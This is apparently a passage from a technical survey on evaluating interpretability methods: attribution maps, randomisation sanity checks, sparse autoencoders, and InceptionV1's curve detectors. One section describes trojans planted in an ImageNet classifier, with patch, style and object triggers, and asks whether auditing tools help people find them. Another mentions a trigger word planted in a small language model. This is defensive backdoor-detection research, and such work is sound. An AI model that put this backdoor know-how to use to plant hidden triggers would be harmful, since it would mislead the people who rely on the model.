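| Test | Did best | Did badly |
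|---|---|---|
| Yang and Kim: contrast between two networks | TCAV, Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation |
| Yang and Kim: ignoring a dog that has no effect | Grad-CAM, plain gradient | Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation |
| Zhou and colleagues: weight on a planted artefact | SHAP | No method was reliable |
| Hesse and colleagues: average of several tests on birds | BagNet; Integrated Gradients among general methods | ProtoPNet |
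| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues: overlap with true importance | DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients | LIME |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues: separating important pixels | LIME | Plain gradient, Integrated Gradients |

Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because the tests measure different things. A method can be good at finding the bird but bad at comparing its beak with its tail, and this weakness appeared in both bird benchmarks. But someone who chose Integrated Gradients for its average score on the cartoon birds would have had no warning that it highlights dogs that don't affect the output.

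The results also depend on the type of network. Lee and colleagues placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds that carried no information about the label. Three gradient-based methods put about 95% of their weight on the foreground for a small convolutional network, but only about 70% for a small vision transformer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer, which can attend to any patch, is less likely to process images locally. It may have been using the background, or the methods may be less accurate on transformers. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't test whether changing the backgrounds changed the transformer's predictions. The transformer's accuracy was only 82%, so it may have learned to rely on irrelevant features.

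When the backgrounds did help predict the label, the share on the foreground fell to around half for both networks. The methods therefore detected a large change in what the networks had learned, which is what someone would need when checking whether a network recognizes cows by the grass behind them.

The ranking of methods also changes with the kind of data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues repeated their comparison on tables of numbers, where the plain gradient was nearly perfect, with an overlap of 0.98. This score is unsurprising, because they defined a feature's true importance as the change in output when the feature drops by one small step, which is almost the definition of a gradient. On time series, the best method was RISE, which hides random parts of the input and had been unremarkable on images. Results on images and text may differ just as much. When Lee and colleagues planted a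 trigger word in a small language model, Integrated Gradients put only 4% of its weight on that word.

### Trojans in ImageNet networks

So far the experimenters have scored maps by calculation. A harder test is whether a method helps people discover a planted cause they don't know about. A *trojan* is a hidden rule that someone trains into a network so that a trigger in the picture produces a label they chose. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve trojans in a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. The triggers were small patches pasted into the picture, styles applied to the whole picture, or ordinary objects, such as a fork, that appeared in the photograph naturally.

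The resulting planted-behaviour model is much closer to a working classifier than a network trained only on cartoon birds is. The central objection is also weaker here, because the experimenters can add a trigger and watch the label change.

Casper and colleagues gave 16 attribution methods pictures that contained a trigger, but the methods still often failed to identify it. An auditor looking for an unknown trojan would not have such pictures, so Casper and colleagues also tested tools that generate images from the network itself, including forms of feature visualisation. People looked at the generated images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. The tools varied greatly in how much they helped, and none let people identify the trigger reliably.

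A follow-up competition in 2024 invited new tools for the same task. The entries set a new record, but the organisers concluded that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still difficult. The test is lenient in giving people eight options to choose from, which a real auditor would not have. But it may also be too strict. If the network had learned to respond to shiny prongs, a picture of shiny prongs would show the trigger accurately, and people might still fail to choose "fork".

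### From toy scenes to photographs

Most of these networks were trained on synthetic images, so their results have to carry over to photographs before they can carry over to text. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic birds, with textured parts and real backgrounds, and found their measurements hardly changed. They also point out that several of their findings match earlier ones on real images, including a human study that found ProtoPNet's matches unconvincing. This is encouraging, but the agreement covers only a few conclusions, and nobody has ground truth for the photographs.

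Yang and Kim make the weaker claim that success on pasted objects doesn't guarantee success on real images, but a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. *AttributionLab* (2023), which makes both the data and the network synthetic, also treats its tests as lenient, presenting them as a way to examine and improve methods before anyone deploys them.

There is some direct evidence that passing a test can be misleading. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports experiments in which users worked with attribution maps. The maps were enough for spotting biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones.

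Toy scenes can also show which of the scores that researchers use on photographs are trustworthy. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* uses its shapes on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds to compare scores that need no ground truth with the true quality of the maps. Networks reached about 99% accuracy on the shapes. Average Drop, a popular score, measures how much the network's confidence falls when only the highlighted areas of a picture are visible. A map that highlights everything gets the best possible Average Drop, and this score had the weakest correlation with true quality. The pattern was similar on the cartoon birds, so the two synthetic benchmarks agreed in this case.

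The paper's own combined score, ARCC, correlated best on the shapes. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DeepLIFT had the highest ARCC of ten standard methods for one convolutional network (0.54) and the lowest for a vision transformer (0.07). If ARCC is right, rankings on photographs depend on the network as much as rankings on toy scenes do. But part of the score rewards compact maps, which suits small shapes. A correct map for a network that recognises a meadow by its overall colour would be broad, and would score lower for it.

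Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing a network, developers train other networks that are guaranteed to use a known cue and try the planned method on those first. For example, a hospital could add a mark to its own X-rays and see whether the method finds it. The result would still concern an artificial cue, but the hospital would not also have to assume that a result from cartoon birds applies to X-rays.

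## Controls with random weights

A hospital could also test an attribution method without marking its X-rays, by replacing the network's weights with random numbers. This erases what the network learned in training, so a map that reflects that learning should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays. Guided Backpropagation produced virtually the same map for the trained network as for a copy with random weights.

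This test relies only on the fact that a random network has learned nothing, so it needs no ground truth about the picture. That fact holds for language models as well as image classifiers, which is why this is one of the few checks that researchers have run in much the same form on both.

### Maps that keep drawing edges

Adebayo and colleagues ran their main experiment on Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting at the layer that produces the scores and working towards the pixels, and recomputed the maps at each stage. They called this cascading randomisation. They also randomised single layers and repeated the test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothes.

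They measured how similar each map was to the original in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order in which the maps rank the pixels, with and without the plus and minus signs that separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. All four measures were close to zero when they compared real maps with pure noise, as they should be.

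The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed a lot when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

With Integrated Gradients and a simpler method, gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, and three of the four measures stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The same pixels stood out, but whether they counted for or against the label had become arbitrary, which someone looking at the picture could easily miss.

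In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. These networks had learned nothing about how digits relate to their labels, and they did no better than guessing on new pictures. The gradient maps changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no network at all. Adebayo and colleagues showed how edges can appear in a map by working through a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over a picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

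$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km},$$

where $a$ is 1 at locations where the filter's result is at least zero and 0 elsewhere. In a patch of clear sky, $a$ is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At the edge of a wing $a$ changes, and the gradient changes with it. The edge therefore shows up even if $w$ is random.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input have the additional problem that the input can stay visible even when the gradient is random. In a picture of a digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient is, and you can still see the digit.

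### When the picture or the measure is to blame

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that a sound method could fail this test because of the images used. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. A map for a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to respond to. ImageNet photographs, which often have one object in the middle, could cause the same problem.

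They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. They also placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps differed from those for random networks. On the paired photographs, its maps also highlighted the object that determined the label.

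This shows that the method can respond to what a network has learned. It doesn't make the X-ray maps more useful, because the method still gave the same result for both networks on those pictures. Yona and Greenfeld also relied on comparing example maps by eye. Guided Backpropagation had done badly on Yang and Kim's pasted objects, so its success may depend on the task as much as its failure does.

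Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with the measurement as well. For a patch in maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the similarity is close to zero, which is the best possible result. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would pass easily. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why the plain gradient did so well.

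An accurate map should also keep some of its structure when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, and the lake should stay blank in the map. Strongly activated areas tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit has random weights, and one group of its inputs is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the more active one.

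Many image networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, the network's scores for the 1,000 labels remained strongly correlated with the originals, so an accurate map should hardly have changed. A transformer's residual stream bypasses layers in a similar way, so the same caution applies to language models.

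Binder and colleagues also blurred the areas with the highest values in each map and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on this test, but worse than both on the randomisation test. They concluded that researchers should use randomisation only to check whether a method responds to the weights at all, not to rank methods that do.

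A method that gives the same map whatever the weights are cannot be explaining what the network learned. Passing the control shows only that a method depends on the weights, and the method may still be wrong about how the network uses them. Partial failures are harder to interpret. If noise helps unsound methods pass nearly as often as sound ones, neither a pass nor a failure should change a researcher's belief about a method much.

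### Integrated Gradients on images and text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the randomisation test on both kinds of data. They concentrated on Integrated Gradients, which gives input $i$ the score

$$\Phi_i=(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

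Here $F$ is the network's output, $x$ is the input and $\bar{x}$ is a baseline such as a black image. The integral averages the gradient as the image changes from the baseline to the input. The factor in front, the input multiplier, is the pixel's value minus its baseline value, and it doesn't depend on the network.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested the method with and without the multiplier. On an Inception image classifier, the maps made with the multiplier still showed the outlines of the picture as the researchers randomised the layers. Without it, the maps looked random from the third stage onwards, and their SSIM with the original was about half as high. Several related methods, including DeepLIFT, also responded to randomisation once the researchers removed their multipliers.

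The text experiment used BERT, a transformer, further trained to classify sentences from film reviews, such as "it is such a fantastic movie", as positive or negative. The scores from both versions of Integrated Gradients changed as soon as the randomisation began. Their median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero, so the multiplier did not preserve the explanation the way it had for images.

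The reason is probably the way researchers combine the scores. BERT represents each token as a vector of several hundred numbers, and Integrated Gradients scores every one of them. Nobody can read those scores individually, so Kokhlikyan and colleagues added them up to get one score per token:

$$s_t=\sum_i (x_{t,i}-\bar{x}_{t,i})\,g_{t,i},$$

where $g_{t,i}$ is the averaged gradient. They suggest that the positive and negative terms largely cancel out.

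Suppose the values of $g$ in a random network are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The score of a single grey-scale pixel then has standard deviation $\sigma|x_p-\bar{x}_p|$. This is zero for a black pixel and large for a white one, so the picture remains visible in the sizes of the scores. The score of a token, however, has standard deviation $\sigma\lVert x_t-\bar{x}_t\rVert$, which depends only on the length of the whole vector. If the vectors have similar lengths, no word reliably stands out. Each word is also as likely to get a negative score as a positive one.

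The failure on images therefore did not carry over to text, so the bird outlines were not a good reason to reject Integrated Gradients for language models.

But the contrast is partly due to the choice of measure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images, which is higher when outlines match, and cosine similarity for text, which depends on signs. When they used signed rank correlation instead, the correlation for image maps also fell to about zero after only the last layer was randomized, as it had in 2018. By that measure, the method passes on both images and text, though only the image maps contain a familiar shape that can mislead people.

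The experiment also compared a convolutional network with a transformer, so it can't separate the effects of data and architecture. Adding up scores over the patch vectors of a vision transformer would help. If cancellation is the explanation, the outlines should fade there too. The evidence is also limited because the main results come from single examples, with averages over ten inputs as a check.

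Passing did not make Integrated Gradients reliable on text, either. It gave very little weight to the trigger word that Lee and colleagues planted.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing so many areas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks, covering attribution maps, SAEs and methods that look for causal mechanisms. It also includes a small demonstration in which a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, could predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent from a BERT with random weights.

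The paper recommends using random networks as a null hypothesis, to show what result to expect if there is nothing to find. If a finding from the trained network beats those from all of 20 random networks, its p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. But the paper calls this "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of control to SAEs. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they trained SAEs on the activations of the trained network and of several random versions. Some versions had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and another had the model's weights from before training.

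They then scored the latents automatically. A language model read passages that strongly activated a latent and described what the latent seemed to detect. The model then used this description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages had activated the latent. A latent scores well if these judgements are accurate.

Random networks often scored about the same as trained ones, especially among the larger models. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. The standard reconstruction measures also did not clearly separate trained networks from random ones.

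The latents themselves were different. One latent from a random network responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. It is easy to describe and predict, but it says nothing about the meaning of the text. A latent from the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t,$$

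where $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks but tended to stay lower in random ones. It isn't a measure of quality, because the control with meaningless vectors also had high entropy. Used together with the description scores, though, it revealed something that those scores had missed: only trained networks had latents that responded to many different words and were still easy to describe.

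A random network can produce tidy latents because it preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose the input is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into $Wx=(WD)z$, which contains the same sparse features in new directions. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network with a ReLU step could make data, even noise, easier to encode sparsely. They did not establish which effect explains the Pythia results.

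An SAE that finds "Stark" in a random network may therefore describe that network accurately. Heap and colleagues originally titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to one that attributes the problem to the metrics. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

This more general fault carried over from images to text, although the particular fault in Integrated Gradients did not. An untrained image network preserves the outline of a bird, and an untrained language model preserves the identity of a word. People recognise both, so both can look like something the network learned. The result also depends on the data in both cases. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers that process chess games, in which SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from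 trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike many word meanings, are not necessarily rare in the data.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. Their experiment on artificial activations had already given them reason to distrust the usual scores, because the SAEs reconstructed the activations fairly well but missed most of the true directions. Almost all the directions the SAEs found were among the most common ones.

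Korznikov and colleagues also ran an easier version in which every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, compared with 43% in the harder version. BatchTopK, which limits active latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered only 3 of 3,200 directions but explained about 67% of the variance. They think TopK did well because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. But on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, TopK's advantage over partly random versions of itself was no larger than other designs' advantage over theirs. They concluded that TopK's earlier success was an artefact of the simple data. Tests on simple images, such as painted shapes and cartoon birds, carry the same risk.

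An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions. The first had frozen random decoder directions. In the second, called soft-frozen, training could adjust the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a frozen random encoder, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

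They compared these with normal SAEs on several tests. In the interpretability test, which resembled Heap and colleagues', a language model described each latent and predicted when it would be active. The probing test measured how well a single latent could identify a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. In the editing test, they replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit would change the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its output for the language spoken there as French.

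The best restricted versions scored close to the normal SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, these scores don't all come from the same version, as the results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B show.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
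| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version with a random decoder did well on probing but badly on editing, and the soft-frozen version did the opposite. Both had trained encoders, which determine when each latent is active. Probing and interpretability scores depend on this, so these versions could still have learned something relevant. The random encoder is a stricter control for those tests, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on interpretability. Its probing score was still well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by luck.

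The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the latents have almost no chance of coming within 0.8 of a given feature, but the latents could still move a long way towards it. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68, so large movements don't explain most of the result.

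Normal SAEs usually did measurably better than the restricted versions. Across two language models, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The results are strong evidence that a high score alone doesn't show that an SAE has found a model's features, but they don't show that random SAEs are as good as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new SAE train the same restricted versions and report the gap on each test.

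They also tried a simpler control on images, comparing trained SAEs for CLIP with SAEs that had entirely random weights. For each latent, they looked at photographs that activated it at different strengths. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 represented clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They made this comparison by eye, but some measures based on labelled images do separate trained from untrained SAEs in vision models.

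## Known features in a real network: the curve detectors of InceptionV1

To confirm that a finding is correct, and not only that it depends on training, researchers need a trained network in which they already know some of the features. InceptionV1, the ImageNet classifier, comes closest. In 2020 and 2021, researchers published a series of articles called Circuits, in which they tried to reverse-engineer the network's units, about 10,000 in all, one by one. They worked for months on ten units that seemed to detect curves, although they had expected to need only a week.

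The ten units are in layer mixed3b, the fifth from the input. The researchers chose them because people in the field disagreed about whether units detect anything meaningful. Nearly everyone accepted that the first layer contains edge detectors, and a curve is only modestly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, and the units are close enough to the input that someone can trace every connection back to the pixels.

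Curve detectors were also unsurprising. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the series, notes that biologists had already found them in the visual cortex of animals. It contrasts them with units that respond where fine detail meets coarse detail, which the researchers had not expected. The best-studied features in the network are therefore ones that people already had a name for.

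### Evidence that the units detect curves

The researchers looked most closely at unit 379, which was active in about 11% of the cases they sampled. They chose photographs at random from every level of activation, because the few with the strongest activations can mislead. Many of the photographs that activated unit 379 most were of clocks, so someone who saw only those might have called it a clock detector. Across the whole range, the strongest activations came from clear curves at one particular angle, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Straight lines left the unit close to its activation threshold, and curves rotated more than 45 degrees from that angle suppressed it.

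Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and pictures with no curve. These groups matched the activations well, but strong activations are so rare that most of the pictures he would call curves barely activate the unit, if at all. The researchers therefore weighted each activation level by its contribution to the unit's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%.

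Cammarata and colleagues put the rest down to noise and labelling mistakes. When they traced activations back to the layer below, many of the pictures labelled as having no curve turned out to contain a faint one. After staring at hundreds of pictures, Cammarata had also found faint curves hard to judge. The explanation is reasonable, but it uses an interpretability method to correct the human labels, which were supposed to be the check.

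Feature visualisation supported the same conclusion. The optimiser produced curves every time, even when its objective also rewarded variety among the images. If a unit had responded about equally to curves and to something unrelated, the images should have shown both.

The best evidence came from a program the researchers wrote to draw curves at any angle and radius. They recorded how each unit responded, and some drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The units were selective for angle but responded to a wide range of radii, and colour made little difference. To test whether any shape at the right angle would activate the units, the researchers drew corners and gradually rounded them, and the response grew as the corner became a curve. The units were also fragile, because some barely visible changes to a drawing moved the activation by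 several standard deviations.

A radial tuning plot summarises the results, showing a unit's response to a curve at each angle as a distance from the centre of a circle. A clean curve detector appears as a single petal. The ten petals in mixed3b cover most of the circle, with each unit's response rising as its neighbour's falls, but there are two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The researchers explained these partly by *double curve* units, which respond to curves at two very different angles and help to fill the gaps.

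*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2021) uses the weights to explain how the network computes the curve detectors' responses. Edge detectors feed units that detect lines and small curves, which feed the larger curve detectors. Each curve detector has positive weights for lines tangent to its curve at each point. The ten detectors use roughly the same pattern of weights, rotated, so someone who understands one understands most of the others.

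To test this account, one of the researchers wrote a program that set about 50,000 weights across five layers of a new network, without consulting the original network's weights. The artificial units responded to drawn curves much as the natural ones did, over a range of angles and radii, but they handled colours and textures less well. This shows that the algorithm works. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses it comes from InceptionV1's own weights. Together, these results give better ground truth about a mechanism than any of the planted causes did.

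Evidence for curve detectors also comes from an earlier study by a separate group using its own methods. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) tested single units of another image classifier the way physiologists test neurons. They found that many units were selective for the curvature of a shape's boundary, wherever the shape appeared in the picture.

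### Sparse autoencoders on the same network

Polysemantic units had blocked the Circuits researchers' progress elsewhere in InceptionV1, so the network was a natural place to try SAEs. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained SAEs on the five early layers and tested the latents with the same kind of drawn curves.

She first had to make sure she was studying the same network as the Circuits work. A widely used copy of InceptionV1 differed from the original in one normalisation step, which changed its behaviour significantly, so the Circuits results would not have been a reliable answer key for that copy.

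Some SAE latents in mixed3b closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at angles where the tuning plot had gaps. SAEs also split some units that responded to several features into separate latents. The Circuits researchers had been unable to classify one unit in an earlier layer, and an SAE divided it into latents for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complicated edges. Another unit, which responded most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a latent for boundaries in general and one for furry boundaries.

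Gorton's most detailed example is unit 359, a double-curve unit. It split mainly into three latents. Two responded to single curves, and the third still responded to double curves. She suspected that the third was an SAE error, so she trained two more SAEs with a heavier sparsity penalty. As the penalty increased, the double-curve latent's maximum activation fell and those of the single-curve latents rose.

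This is consistent with the unit storing two features in superposition, but doesn't establish that it does. A heavier penalty pushes an SAE towards sparser codes whether or not the network treats the two curves as separate. Later layers also receive the output of unit 359 itself, and Gorton didn't test whether they respond differently to its two curves.

Gorton describes the paper as a very early report. She presents examples she believes are representative and says she isn't trying to defend the trend systematically. She doesn't report how many of the ten known detectors the SAE recovered or how many latents made no sense, so readers can't calculate a success rate to compare with another method's.

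The matches with known detectors are also only weak evidence that a method works, though failing to find those detectors would be a bad sign. The detectors are single units, so a dictionary that copied every unit would reproduce all ten petals. SAEs are meant to find features that no single unit shows, and the Circuits work provides no list of those features to check against.

### Whether the answer key is independent

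Another weakness of the answer key is that interpretability researchers produced it, relying partly on feature visualisation and attribution. It turned out to have gaps. Two interpretability methods might also agree because they share a bias, for instance towards things that people can name.

The drawn curves remove much of this worry. The experimenter sets the angle, and neither the Circuits methods nor the SAE influences it. If a latent responds to a curve at 40 degrees and hardly at all to other angles, that measurement holds even if every earlier article was wrong. The drawn curves also make it possible to correct the key, since Gorton could use them to identify curve latents that weren't on the list.

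However, the drawings can't show that the network uses a latent's direction. If two neighbouring detectors have overlapping petals, a direction that mixes them equally can respond most strongly to an angle in between, so a latent could fill a gap without representing anything the network uses as a feature. Gorton didn't change these latents and observe the effect on later layers. She also didn't compare them with the latents of a partly random dictionary, as Korznikov and colleagues later did. A clean single petal seems unlikely to arise often by luck, but that comparison would show how often it does.

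Geometry provides another answer that doesn't depend on any interpretability method. A straight line looks the same after half a turn, while a curve needs a full turn. A follow-up paper, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024), used a variant of the SAE that takes the activations for one image and predicts them for 32 versions of it (16 rotations, and the same 16 with the image flipped). Each latent's dictionary vector has 32 blocks, one for each version.

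The blocks of line latents repeated after half a turn, as they should, and those of curve latents repeated only after a full turn. The method used no prior information about lines or curves, so this is a small but real success against an independent standard.

The blocks also show which latents are rotated versions of each other. If $g$ is a rotation or flip, applying it to a latent just rearranges the blocks, so Gorton measured the similarity of latents $i$ and $j$ by

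$$S_{ij}=\max_{g}\,\cos\big(f_i,\;g(f_j)\big),$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are their dictionary vectors. Two curve latents at different angles have a high score because some rotation lines them up. When Gorton grouped the latents by this score, the groups largely corresponded to families that the Circuits researchers had described. The latents of an ordinary SAE formed less distinct groups.

But that comparison changed the similarity measure as well as the SAE. For the ordinary SAE, Gorton used plain cosine similarity, which doesn't account for rotation, so some of the improvement may come from the measure. The families are also a weaker standard than drawn curves, because the Circuits researchers had called some of them categories of convenience and had given many of the units only a few minutes' attention.

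### One curve feature or many

The number of curve features to find is also unclear. The network has ten well-known curve units, but the angle of a curve is continuous, so an SAE might represent it with ten latents or with fifty. We can't tell from the tuning plot which is right.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied this problem using simple data, points on a circle. A *feature manifold* is a feature that varies continuously in several dimensions, as the angle of a curve does. They found that an SAE could keep lowering its loss by dividing the circle among more latents, up to dozens.

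The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose $n$ latents have directions of length one, spaced evenly round a circle of radius one, and the SAE rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest directions. The average penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is then

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

It is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and about 1.01 for 24. The reconstruction is perfect in every case, so the extra latents add no information about the data and only lower this value.

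Some of the latents that fill gaps among the curve detectors could exist for this reason. The same incentive might also use up latents that would otherwise find rarer features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, in which the most common feature was a manifold of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. But when they also varied the points' distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents early on. Faint and clear curves in photographs might produce similar variation. Michaud and colleagues left open whether SAEs on real networks have this problem.

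*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses the curve detectors as a test whose answer was known in advance, and argues more firmly that this answer needs revising. Its method resembles an SAE but switches whole blocks of directions on and off, and an active block can use its directions in any combination. One 16-dimensional block stayed active for drawn curves at every angle. The paper concludes that units and SAE latents both split one continuous feature into pieces, and that the large number of curve latents is a product of the SAE.

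They then examined how the block represents the curve's angle. As a drawn curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's output follows a closed loop, which they decomposed into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. To rule out noise as the source of the second and third waves, they fed the block an artificial input containing only the slowest wave plus a matched amount of noise. Those two waves then accounted for only 0.04% each. They linked the second wave to an earlier observation that some curve units respond again when the curve is turned by 180 degrees.

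The test shows that the faster waves come from the network, but it isn't evidence for one continuous feature over a set of separate detectors. A detector that responds to a narrow range of angles has a tuning curve with a narrow bump, which one slow wave can't produce. Ten separate detectors would therefore produce faster waves too. Each of the ten units also passes through its own ReLU before reaching the next layer, so the units, unlike the latents, are part of the network however someone describes it. Both descriptions may be correct, because the activity of ten detectors can form one continuous loop.

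The number of curve latents is therefore a poor score when checking a method against the curve detectors. An SAE that finds 30 isn't necessarily better than one that finds 12. Better tests are whether the method covers every angle and whether changing its latents has the expected effect on later layers.

### Curves compared with later features

Drawn curves work well as a test because a curve has few properties that matter, and the experimenter can vary each of them. Drawings are already less adequate in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b. One unit there looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also had puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The Circuits researchers decided it was better thought of as detecting tilted circles in three dimensions, which the drawings alone would not have revealed.

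Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on mixed4a and the four layers after it. In the middle layers of this range, several latents seemed to detect animals facing left or right, or animals on one side of the picture. Later layers had latents for fluffy white fur, dogs' legs and particular kinds of dog. The feature visualisations were often too abstract to read, so Bozoukov relied heavily on photographs that activated each latent.

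The paper offers examples rather than a full catalogue. Some of its claims would be easy to test further. For example, a latent for animals facing left should respond much less to a mirrored photograph, which is nearly as clean a test as rotating a curve. A latent for dog fur would be harder to test, because no short program can draw fur in every relevant variation, and it is hard to say which variations are relevant.

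Curves may be unusually easy even for their own layer. InceptionV1's later layers, from mixed3a on, have parallel branches with filters of different sizes. To save computing power, Gorton trained her SAEs for mixed3a and mixed3b on one branch each, assuming that a feature would mostly stay within a branch. When she later trained an SAE on all of mixed3b, many latents drew on several branches, so an SAE trained on a single branch would miss part of those features. Curve latents were among those most concentrated in the branch with 5-by-5 filters. The most concentrated latent had about 80% of its positive weight there. In a preliminary test on mixed5b, close to the output, most latents were spread more widely.

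So the features with the best ground truth also need the least disentangling. Finding them shows that an SAE can recover a simple, regular feature represented by a few neighbouring units. This is only weak evidence that it can recover more abstract features, which have no obvious equivalent of a curve's angle to vary.

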